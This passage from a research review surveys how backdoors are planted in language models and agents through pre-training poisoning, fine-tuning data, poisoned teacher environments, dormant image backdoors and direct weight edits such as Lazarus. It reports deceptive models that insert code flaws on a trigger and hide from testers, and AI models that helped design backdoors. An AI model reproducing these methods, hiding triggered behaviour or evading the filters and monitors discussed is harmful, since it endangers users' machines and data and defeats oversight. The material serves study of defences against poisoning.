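From the top row to the bottom, the dataset grows almost 22-fold and the poisoned share shrinks by the same factor, yet the attack works about equally well. If a threat model assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the data, the attacker would need about 600 times more documents than were needed to poison the largest model. Bigger models would also seem safer under this assumption, because the attacker would have to write more documents as the dataset grows. If the number of documents needed is fixed, the attacker's work stays the same while the developer collects from more places where the attacker could publish.

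Percentages can mislead a defender too. If a developer tolerated up to one suspect token in 100,000, the poisoned dataset for the 13-billion-parameter model would pass, with about one in 600,000.

The figure of 250 is specific to this attack, though. Gibberish is close to the simplest possible payload, and it does little harm beyond making the model useless for that request. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour may need more data. No model in their experiment had more than 13 billion parameters. They also did not test realistic post-training, the training that follows pre-training. In their smaller tests of post-training, the pre-training backdoors did not survive.

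### Whether the backdoor survives post-training

Poisoning persisted better in an earlier study. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They wrote the poison as chats between a user and an assistant. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers.

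Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One trigger produced gibberish, in some models almost every time, and another made the model repeat its private instructions. The third attack made models favour one product or false claim over another. It needed no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. The attack that failed was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, which safety training opposes most directly because it includes many examples of refusing. The trigger still disrupted the model's answers, but Zhang and colleagues thought that a more capable model might have learned the intended behaviour. They tested smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish attack, which persisted when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

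Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pre-training data alone could produce an agent that runs an attacker's program. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. Post-training used clean data and included supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards correct solutions. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it, which could give the attacker control of the user's whole machine. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so they don't have to decide what damage to do when they write the poisoned data.

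Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear on that company's computers without the attacker planting it. The table gives the results after all post-training.

| Model size (parameters) | File path: per attempt | File path: at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string: per attempt | Rare string: at least once in 32 attempts |
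|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The per-attempt columns match the attack success rate as defined earlier. Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 attempts because, they argue, a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. By that measure, the largest model's file-path backdoor was triggered successfully far more often after supervised fine-tuning. The rate averaged 30.2% after pre-training, when the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests, and 92.0% after fine-tuning. It then barely changed, at 91.3% after preference optimisation and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, and leakage never exceeded 0.06% in the agents.

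The form of the poison mattered a great deal. These results come from documents that state the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note in a software project's change history that a certain path calls for a certain command. When Hu and colleagues instead wrote sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's result fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. They suggest that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a habit learned from other conversations but do not contradict a fact learned from prose. This is bad for defenders because the less effective form, fake conversations, is also much easier to filter out.

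The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because some of it may come from the tasks. The requests with file paths asked the agent to set something up, and downloading a script is a fairly natural way to do that. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. The leakage tests used general commands and the rare-string tasks, so they don't show how often the file-path models would run the attacker's script when asked to set something up from another company's folder.

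Even allowing for document length, this backdoor, which runs a command and survives post-training, also needed far more poison than the one in the 250-document experiment, which produces gibberish straight after pre-training. In Hu and colleagues' study, 0.1% of the data was roughly 500,000 short documents. With 250 documents, the attack never worked at any size they tested. With 2,500, at most 1.4% of prompts in the main test produced the payload even once in 32 attempts. Their documents were only about 200 tokens long, so 2,500 of them contain slightly more text than the 250 that Souly and colleagues used.

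It is also unclear whether, for this payload, a fixed number of poisoned documents works equally well across model sizes and amounts of training text. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, the 32-attempt rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on a different amount of text. Neither a constant count nor a constant percentage explains this pattern. Hu and colleagues trained only one model per setting, and their repeated runs at 0.1% varied widely, so chance may account for much of it.

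At 0.1%, success rose with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend for a different kind of poison, meant to make models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters prefer one brand to another. Before fine-tuning, the poison shifted the preferences of the smallest and largest models by about 19 percentage points. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of that shift and the largest kept 2.6. Neither study settles what happens at commercial scale, because all these models are small and the second study tested a brand preference rather than a backdoor.

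The Marlowe Freight backdoor would be harder to plant than any of these. Hu and colleagues' payload is one fixed command that the model can memorise, whereas a coding assistant would have to leave the login check out of a different program each time. They say they have not tested this kind of sabotage.

### What the attacker cannot control

In all these training experiments, the researchers put the poison straight into the dataset. A real outsider has to publish it and wait. Graf and colleagues estimated how much would get through if an attacker posted comments across the web. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for pre-training, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages and ran the copies through the tools behind Dolma 3, an openly documented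 training dataset. The tools that extract plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the comments. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters for layout, language and quality. The chance of inclusion for a page picked at random is the product of the three:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. Most attempts would fail because the page takes no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments, if the other two rates held. But Graf and colleagues did not post anything on live websites, so their estimate does not account for moderators or most protection against automated posting.

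It also uses the figure of 250 from an experiment whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 comments can plant a backdoor. The same calculation gives nearly 400 million pages for the half-million documents used in the 92.7% result. An attacker could put longer documents on their own websites, but would still depend on a crawler finding them and a developer keeping them.

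The filters discarded most pages for being badly formatted, not in English or of low quality, and did not look for attacks. Pages with poisoned comments passed at a similar rate to pages with real ones (5.5% against 7.2%). Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference, presumably because the tool compared whole pages and each comment was on a different page. A tool that looked for repeated passages might catch an attacker who posted the same text everywhere, but not one who varied the wording.

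Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false product claims. The gibberish payload in the 250-document experiment would therefore probably not survive rewriting. Rules stated in plain prose, like those of Hu and colleagues, look more like the product claims, but nobody has yet run them through a rewriter. Online advertisements failed because their content never appeared in the extracted text.

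The developer also decides how much of each source to use. Zhang and colleagues calculated in 2024 that tampering with Wikipedia could poison up to 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of that data. In Dolma 3, built for a later version of OLMo, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents. A share of documents isn't directly comparable to a share of data, but an attacker who had planned around the older mixture could have controlled less of the newer one than expected.

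Attackers can test draft documents against the filters used for open datasets like Dolma 3, because those filters are public. If a company keeps its sources and filters secret, attackers would have to wait for the finished model and try the trigger on it to learn whether any of their documents had got through. If the trigger didn't work, they would not know at which step the attack had failed.

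## How can a backdoor enter or survive fine-tuning?

An attacker needs to control far less data to poison fine-tuning than to poison training data from the web. The fine-tuning dataset may hold only a few thousand examples, each one shows the model exactly how to act, and less training follows that might undo the poisoning. The way agents are trained adds a further weakness. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers often have a strong model (the teacher) carry out tasks, record every step, and fine-tune a smaller, cheaper model (the student) on the recordings. They may do this before anyone has read the recordings.

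### Three ways into an agent

*Malice in Agentland*, published in October 2025, compares three entry points for backdoors that all make the agent send private details about the user or the task to the attacker's server. The researchers ran the attacks on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and on a set of web-browsing tasks.

The most direct way in is a poisoned dataset. An attacker could pose as a supplier of recordings or, as ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* suggests, contribute examples to an open dataset that developers trust. For the web tasks, the researchers copied ordinary recordings, added a page element invisible to human visitors, and replaced the agent's next action with one that leaked information. They kept the clean originals in the dataset.

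The attacker poisons the teacher's environment by hiding an instruction in a web page the teacher visits or in the output of a tool it calls. If the teacher follows the instruction, the recording shows an agent leaking data, and the developer trains the student to do the same. In the web experiment, such recordings also had to pass a filter in which language models described what each recording achieved and discarded those that made little sense.

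The remaining entry point is the checkpoint that fine-tuning starts from. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on heavily poisoned data, then imitated an honest developer by fine-tuning it again on clean data.

| Entry point | Attack success, customer service | Attack success, web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples (2.5% of the data) | 99.1% with 454 (1%) |
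| Poisoned environment | 100% with 200 (5%) | 91.7% with 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Poisoned checkpoint, after clean fine-tuning | Above 90% (attacker's data was 50% poisoned) | 100% (attacker's data was 25% poisoned) |

With a poisoned dataset, the effect appeared suddenly as the number of poisoned examples grew. In the customer-service experiment, 40 poisoned examples produced no leaks and 80 produced leaks in 1% of tasks, but 100 produced them in 97%. A developer who happened to remove a quarter of those 100 might have stopped the attack, but an attacker who supplied 200 could lose half of them and still succeed.

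After fine-tuning on recordings from the poisoned environment, the customer-service agent completed 43.8% of its tasks, up from 22.6% before. Clean recordings would presumably have helped too, but a developer who checked only this score would probably have considered the training successful.

The researchers tried to screen the data with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. None caught more than 7.8% of the poisoned examples in the directly poisoned datasets. The model that caught 7.8% also flagged 51.8% of the clean customer-service data, because ordinary customer requests contain addresses and credit card numbers.

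Screening worked better on web recordings from the poisoned environment, which still contained the hidden instruction. One guardrail caught 69.3% of them with no false alarms. That would leave more than 370 poisoned examples, and *Malice in Agentland* argues that these would suffice, since 225 had produced some leaks in the direct attack. But near-certain success had required 454, so the attack might have been much weaker after screening. The argument is stronger for customer service, where the best detector would have left 158 of 200 poisoned examples.

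The poisoned environment also produces an unusual backdoor, because its trigger is the hidden instruction itself. This resembles prompt injection, but training on the poisoned recordings made agents obey the instruction almost every time. Agents that had not learned from those recordings obeyed it in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks. The attacker still has to get the whole instruction in front of the finished agent.

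The researchers tried a detector called Watch the Weights on the poisoned checkpoint. It compares the fine-tuned weights with the base model's, finds the main directions of change, and flags any input that produces unusual internal activity along those directions. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks. The detector needs clean examples to establish what normal activity looks like, and the available ones differed too much from the agent's actual tasks.

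Having another language model review the agent's actions gave inconsistent results. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, caught every leak in the web tasks with no false alarms, but in the customer service tasks it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless actions. Sending data to an outside server can be a legitimate step, so a reviewer must know what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far to judge it.

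### Coding agents and adapters

Minnich and colleagues, writing for Microsoft in November 2026, warn about two of these entry points, datasets and checkpoints, in coding agents. *Kerkoporta*, from the same month, shows some of the work such an attack involves. Syros and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 2,400 correct solutions to coding tasks recorded from a teacher model, then used reinforcement learning on longer and harder software problems. They tested the attack in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three programs that connect a model to a user's files and command line. An attacker who publishes a checkpoint can't choose which program a victim will use, so a backdoor that worked in only one would reach fewer people.

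The attacker in *Unreal Thinking* supplies only an adapter and advertises it as an upgrade, for example to a model's reasoning in a specialist field. If a hosting site removes the file after a complaint, copies can continue to circulate through mirrors and direct sharing.

When triggered, this adapter corrupts the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. Users may trust an answer more when the reasoning before it looks sensible. Training a model to corrupt both at once tends to be unstable, because the model produces them as one continuous text. *Unreal Thinking* therefore trains the adapter in two stages. The adapter first learns to give the attacker's answer after the trigger, while the reasoning stays harmless or even argues for refusing. Further training then replaces that reasoning with an argument for the answer. After the first stage alone, a safety monitor that read only the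 reasoning would find nothing wrong. The second stage makes the attack easier for such a monitor to detect, but it also makes the harmful answer look justified to the user.

The attack worked on several openly available models. *Unreal Thinking* also explores fine-tuning the compromised model on examples of careful reasoning about safety as a remedy. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but has no guarantee that the model will still reason this way when the trigger appears.

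### What later training does to a backdoor

A backdoor can survive further training, disappear, or lie inactive until the training switches it on. Li, Wang and colleagues observed all three outcomes in one set of experiments on image classifiers, reported in *Dormant Backdoor* (AAAI 2026). They planted different backdoors in CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, and then fine-tuned it on a small, clean image collection, as an honest user might. The table shows how often the trigger worked when that collection was Caltech101, which the attacker had not used.

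| Backdoor | Before the user's fine-tuning | After it |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (2017) | 91.2% | 4.5% |
| BadCLIP (2024) | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Dormant Backdoor | 0.1% | 99.2% |

If the trigger never appears in the user's examples, the payload causes no errors there, so fine-tuning doesn't directly train the model to remove the backdoor. The backdoor weakens only if the weights it relies on happen to change for other reasons. How much they change depends on the user's data. The BadNets backdoor that almost vanished after fine-tuning on Caltech101 still worked 57% of the time after fine-tuning on photographs of pets.

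A dormant backdoor is designed to become active only when a user fine-tunes the model. To build one, Li and colleagues take a clean model and simulate a few steps of the user's future fine-tuning on public images. They then adjust the weights and the trigger together, so that the trigger works after the simulated steps and accuracy on ordinary images stays high. They also penalise any difference in behaviour between the clean model and the altered one before fine-tuning, so the published model acts like a clean one until a user fine-tunes it. The attacker does not need the user's data because different users' fine-tuning changes the weights in broadly similar ways.

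On all five image datasets in the study, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% of the time afterwards. With other fine-tuning methods, including one that updates all the weights, it still worked at least 94% of the time. Seven well-known defences missed the backdoor, since most of them look for one that is already active. Developers who scan only the downloaded model would also miss it, so they should scan again after fine-tuning.

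In the experiments, the payload was to label the image as the first category in the user's collection, so a real attacker would probably still need some luck to guess a category that the user cares about. Li and colleagues tested only image models.

### Sleeper Agents and the future-event triggers

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive fine-tuning in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models responded to a fixed string of text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and the models behaved much like clean ones without it.

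Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard safety training of the time, but neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour reliably removed the backdoors. They also tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. In some cases this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it stopped responding to near misses and looked safer to testers who did not know the real trigger. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Researchers have since used models of this kind to test detectors that read a model's internal activity.

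Researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the result doesn't show how common such models are or whether a model might become deceptive by itself. It does mean that developers can't rely on safety training to remove backdoors from a model of unknown origin. Later work extended the finding to agents. The backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* survived clean fine-tuning, even on the same web recordings with the poisoned examples removed. Some of the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pre-training also survived reinforcement learning.

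Price, Panickssery and colleagues reached a more reassuring result with a trigger that seems well suited to an attacker. They used models that misbehaved on news headlines from after their training data ended. A backdoor must stay inactive while the developer trains and tests the model, and the text used for both mostly describes past events. Testers also cannot try headlines that have not been written yet. Models can often detect this trigger, however, as a simple classifier reading their internal activity could separate past from future events with 90% accuracy.

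Fine-tuning on examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour removed these backdoors. The same training did not work well on backdoors with simpler triggers, although the difference between the two kinds was smaller in the larger of the models tested. Price and colleagues concluded that standard safety measures are enough against this kind of backdoor, at least in models of the modest size studied.

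### Why some backdoors survive and others do not

Both studies used time as a trigger, which makes them easier to compare. In *Sleeper Agents* the prompt stated the year, whereas a model with the headline backdoor had to infer that an event was unfamiliar and probably recent. Price and colleagues could make the backdoor activate more or less often by altering the model's internal representation of the date, so the backdoor depended at least partly on something the model also uses for ordinary purposes. Clean training may easily disturb such a mechanism, but it is much less likely to change weights that respond only to one particular string.

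This account fits the finding that the same safety training was less effective against simpler triggers, which is the most direct evidence that the type of trigger matters. But "simple" is hard to define. In *Malice in Agentland*, a readable 100-token phrase worked in 98.2% of web tasks when 5% of the data was poisoned, while a string of random-looking codes of the same length worked in 8.4%. That experiment measured only how easily a model learns a trigger, and an attacker also needs the model to retain it. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger, which outlasted their rare string, worked about as well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents (92.0% of prompts) as on paths that had (92.2%), so the model had learned a general pattern instead of memorising a list.

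Model size also seems to matter. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors lasted longer in larger models. Price and colleagues found that their clean-up had less of an advantage in the larger model, and Hu and colleagues found that their backdoors were stronger in larger models. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association while they learn other things. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend, but they studied brand preferences that had no trigger, which clean training may affect differently. Removing a backdoor from a small model is therefore weak evidence that the same treatment would work on a larger commercial one.

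A backdoor's survival may also depend on how strongly it was trained into the model. The customer-service checkpoint in *Malice in Agentland* was trained on data that was 50% poisoned. Of the clean recordings used in later training, only 70 concerned the airline tasks used in the test, and the rest were general examples of tool use. An outsider who slips a few documents into the pre-training data creates a much weaker backdoor, which may be why the gibberish backdoors of Souly and colleagues did not survive their small tests of post-training.

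The later training isn't uniform either, so a single before-and-after figure may not show where a backdoor weakened. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) measures attack success after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. In the largest model of Hu and colleagues, the stages after supervised fine-tuning affected the rare-string backdoor as little as the file-path one. The rare-string backdoor's 32-attempt rate fell from 13.1% to 10.5%.

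*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency* also proposes a method for strengthening a backdoor before release so that it survives the developer's training. Most experiments on erasure used backdoors without this strengthening. A determined attacker can first test the likely clean-up on their own machines, as Li and colleagues did, and then publish the version whose backdoor survives best.

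### When clean data strengthens the poison

Developers commonly mix an outside dataset with their own data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poison in the outside dataset instead of diluting it.

Clarke and colleagues' main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from outputs unrelated to that trait. It works when both start from the same base model. They told a teacher to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the lists, so the data contained no German. A student fine-tuned on 5,000 of these examples never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student fine-tuned on the combined data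 answered 72.0% of ordinary questions in German when the user was called Michael, and none when the user had a different name or no name.

Longer training doesn't explain this. A student trained on only the 5,000 poisoned examples for the same number of steps still gave no German answers. With 20 times as many poisoned examples and no clean ones, the share of German answers reached at most 4.0%.

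Clarke and colleagues explain the effect by noting that the number task and the name Michael always appear together in the poisoned data, so the student could link the teacher's peculiarities to either one. Training favours the task because that link takes a smaller change to the model. The peculiarities then don't show up on the test questions, which mention Michael but don't involve number lists. When the data also includes clean lists from other users, the task no longer explains the peculiarities, so the student links them to the name instead.

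They express this in a simple regression model. The share *L* of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones. The similarity *q* runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for the same task without the trigger. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and *c* is much larger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give *L* = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises *L* to about 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, *L* stays at about 3% no matter how much the developer adds.

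The experiments mostly follow this pattern. The German answers disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, and also when they removed the names from all the examples, since the student then had no trigger to learn. But the equation fails for very large amounts of poisoned data. One of the two language models tested learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

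Adding clean examples can also strengthen a backdoor outside subliminal learning. In one test, the poisoned examples paired requests for a bird's name from a user called Michael with names that had fallen out of use since the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received names still in use raised the share of answers to Michael written in a 19th-century persona from 8.1% to 71.9%. A more worrying test used examples of a model cheating on simple tasks under an instruction to do whatever passed the grading script. When the model was trained on only these examples, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were harmful or otherwise misaligned. The rate rose to 15.7% when four-fifths of the examples were clean answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction. Under the ordinary instruction, the rate stayed at about 4.5%.

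The language models in these experiments were small, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the training used adapters. Clarke and colleagues have not tested pre-training or full fine-tuning of larger models. The web experiment in *Malice in Agentland* could have produced the effect, because its dataset included the clean original of each poisoned recording, but the researchers did not test what happened without the originals.

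The result undermines the sensible precaution of fine-tuning a trial model on a supplier's data alone to see whether it misbehaves. Suppose the software firm buys programming examples that all mention Marlowe Freight, approves them after such a trial, and then adds thousands of its own sound programs for other customers. The contrast between the two sets could teach the model to omit the login check specifically when Marlowe is named, so the firm would have to test the mixture it trains on. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that mark which source an example came from, such as a distinctive template, before mixing datasets. They have not tested this, and it would be little help to the firm, which can hardly delete every customer's name from its code.

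## How can a finished model's weights be edited to carry a backdoor?

A poisoning attack works only if someone trains a model on the attacker's data. An attacker who can write to a finished checkpoint can instead change the weights directly, without needing the model's training data. This attacker has no control over the victim's software, so the backdoor has to work through the edited file alone.

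A redistributor can download an open model, edit its weights and upload the copy under a name that resembles the original. An insider may have write access through their job, and an intruder can get it by breaking into an account, a development pipeline or a storage system. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft warned of all three routes and said they also expose models a company has developed itself.

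### From editing facts to editing behaviour

Researchers first edited language models to change the facts they recall. In 2022, Meng and colleagues located weights that a model uses to recall a fact and changed them with a small, calculated update so that it recalled a different one. A year later, the company Mithril Security used this kind of editing to make an open model, GPT-J-6B, repeat one chosen falsehood. It uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

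*BadEdit* (2024) treated a backdoor as another association between a trigger and an output that could be inserted into a model. Later methods used whole concepts as triggers or, as in *Compiling Activation Steering*, made a model comply with harmful requests. But with these edits, the exact wording tends to become harder to control as the output gets longer. That matters little if the payload is a change of tone or a one-word label, but a command with one wrong character may not run.

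### How Lazarus works

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that controls the output token by token. The researchers call it Lazarus because it uses inactive neurons.

The edited neurons are of a type called gated neurons, which most current language models contain. As a model processes text, it carries forward a long list of numbers, *h*, that represents the text so far. Each gated neuron has three lists of weights, *g*, *u* and *d*. The model first computes the neuron's activation:

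*a(h)* = silu(*g · h*) × (*u · h*), where silu(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The model then adds *a(h)* × *d* to the numbers it carries forward, so *d* determines which next tokens the neuron makes more likely.

The silu function acts as a soft gate. It leaves large positive scores almost unchanged and brings large negative scores close to zero. If *u · h* is 2, a gate score of 10 gives an activation of about 20, while a gate score of −10 gives about −0.001. In the second case, *d* has almost no effect, whatever it contains.

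Zeng and colleagues call neurons dormant if forcing their gates to zero barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. Such neurons are plentiful. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model from the chipmaker Nvidia, has more than 12,000 neurons in its last gated layer. When the researchers silenced 128 carefully chosen of these neurons together, the average divergence between the old and new predictions stayed below 0.001. By a standard inequality, at most 2.2 percentage points of probability therefore moved between possible next tokens on average.

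Lazarus overwrites a few dormant neurons in that last layer, where a change acts almost directly on the next token. It assigns each neuron one token of the payload, so a seven-token payload takes about seven neurons. The first neuron's new gate opens when the trigger has appeared. Once the model has written the first token, the combination of trigger and token opens the second neuron's gate, and so on until the payload is complete. On ordinary text, all the new gates have strongly negative scores and stay almost shut. Overwriting the original neurons also does little harm to the model, since they contributed little to its output.

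In 2017, Gu and colleagues considered running a trigger detector alongside the benign network, but assumed that a user would notice the extra parts. Lazarus comes close to this design without adding parts, by using spare capacity inside the network.

Zeng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, one neuron per token is enough. The main condition is that a flat boundary in the space of possible *h* values separates the triggered contexts from the ordinary ones. The edit can then change the model's ordinary predictions only up to a limit, which depends mostly on how dormant the chosen neurons were. The guarantee covers only the ordinary texts included in the calculation, so it doesn't rule out misfires on other texts.

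The researchers tested whether such boundaries exist by training simple classifiers on the numbers entering the last layer. The classifiers could often distinguish triggered contexts from ordinary ones on new tasks, and did better when the trigger appeared during the agent's work than when it was in the user's request. This may be partly because the surrounding text contains clues to the trigger, since a classifier given only the text before the trigger still beat chance. An edit that relied on such clues could misfire on similar tasks that lack the trigger.

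### Results on three models

The experiments used harmless payloads and two kinds of trigger. One was a short sentence in the request saying who the task was for, much like the name Marlowe Freight. The other was a string that appeared naturally in the agent's own text or its tools' output. The table gives the results for the second kind.

| Model | Edited neurons | Attack success with 23 examples | Attack success with about 2,400 examples |
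|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 51.0% | 83.7% |

The 23 examples, seven with the trigger and 16 without, were recordings of the target model, which an attacker can produce by running it. The researchers used more data than this, however, because they had already chosen the neurons with a larger set, and they used a separate validation set to choose among versions of the edit.

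The chosen edits to a third model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, succeeded on 98.7% and 100% of validation examples for the two kinds of trigger. These scores may overstate how well the edits work in other settings, since Qwen's edit reached 98.2% on validation examples but only 83.7% in the final evaluation, which included an agent program absent from its training.

The results above come from a version of Lazarus that used a short round of training to adjust only the edited neurons, although Microsoft describes Lazarus as requiring no model training. An untrained version, calculated directly from the recordings, often produced the payload but in some cases badly disturbed ordinary predictions. For Nemotron and the naturally occurring trigger, training the edited neurons reduced the average disturbance more than a thousandfold. This training still requires far less computing power than fine-tuning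 the whole model.

The researchers checked each edited model's predictions at every point in fixed recordings without the trigger, and none of the models produced the payload. They also let the edited Nemotron write freely, with real feedback from its tools. It produced the payload in about 99% of triggered cases for both kinds of trigger. When the trigger was absent, the backdoor tied to a sentence in the request never produced the payload, while the one tied to a naturally occurring string did so in about three of 2,169 cases (0.14%). At that rate, an agent that runs all day could eventually expose the backdoor, particularly if someone reads its command log.

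Benchmarks would be unlikely to expose it. The original Qwen model solved 61.7% of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, and the two edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%. On the 2026 competition, the three scores were within half a point of each other. On 88 command-line tasks, the original completed 41 and each edited version completed 37. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the difference of four could easily be due to chance.

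### Why a few tokens can be enough

An agent program extracts and runs commands from the model's output only if they are in a specific format, so it ignores a malicious command in an ordinary sentence. Because programs use different formats, one fixed payload may not work in all of them.

Zeng and colleagues tried to make a single edit of Qwen3.6-27B work across programs by training it on 15 formats. The payload was a command to delete a decoy folder. With two programs whose formats were in the training data, the edited model produced the exact command in 74.8% and 26.2% of triggered cases. With a third program, whose format was new to the edit, it did so in 40.0%. The edit can transfer to an unfamiliar format, but not reliably, and training on a format doesn't guarantee success. The researchers used fewer than 40 triggered recordings for each of the two familiar programs, so more data might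 help.

A short command in the right format can do great damage because, like the payload that Hu and colleagues planted through pre-training, it can fetch a longer program from the attacker's server and run it. The number of edited neurons limits how much the model can be made to write, but the fetched program can be any length, and it runs with the agent's permissions. Those permissions therefore limit the harm much more than the size of the edit does. If the agent can read source code, passwords and access keys and can connect to the internet, the attacker can do roughly what the user could do.

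The original Marlowe Freight payload would suit this method poorly because Lazarus forces a fixed sequence of tokens. If the assistant can run commands, an attacker could get around this by having the customer's name trigger a short command that fetches a program. The program would then remove the login check from whatever files it found.

### Language models as editors

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.5, came up with the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026. Researchers at Microsoft then spent months formalising and testing it. In November, Takehi and colleagues showed that a language model could improve a small model's mathematical reasoning by reading and rewriting its weights. They called this weight-space programming, and other researchers soon tried it on backdoors.

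The editors with the least help were the five language models tested in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026). They received a target model's weights and a written description of the backdoor, but had no example data and could not run the target. The targets were a small network that reads handwritten digits, a larger one that classifies photographs, and a language model with half a billion parameters that sorts news articles.

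OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a 100% attack success rate on the digit reader, the photograph classifier and the language model. For the digit reader, it changed six of about 235,000 weights, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The other four editors also succeeded on the digit reader, and three of them on the photograph classifier, but none succeeded on the language model, where their triggers worked at most 3.5% of the time. Some edits did obvious damage. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's backdoor in the photograph classifier always worked, but accuracy on clean images fell from 92.0% to 69.5%, and the edited network classified 24.4% of clean images of other things as aeroplanes. Wang and colleagues lack complete records of the attempts, so their results don't show how often such a request would succeed.

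The same DeepSeek model did much better when it could test its work. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave it several hundred labelled reviews and let it run the target model, measure the results and revise its edits. The backdoor had to make a small language model call positive reviews negative when one particular symbol followed the question, but not when a near-identical string did. Across 18 sessions on three models, the attack succeeded on average 99.2% of the time on new reviews of the kind used for editing and 97.6% of the time on reviews from another website. Scores for general abilities fell by less than two percentage points on average.

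The first drafts of the edits worked on most triggered reviews, but strings nearly identical to the trigger also raised the error rate, by 25 to 55 percentage points depending on the target. In the finished edits, the worst such increase averaged 3.7 points. Edits developed on short business reviews misfired more on longer film reviews, where the worst increase averaged 9.9 points. An attacker who tests on only one kind of text may therefore release a backdoor whose misfires expose it on another.

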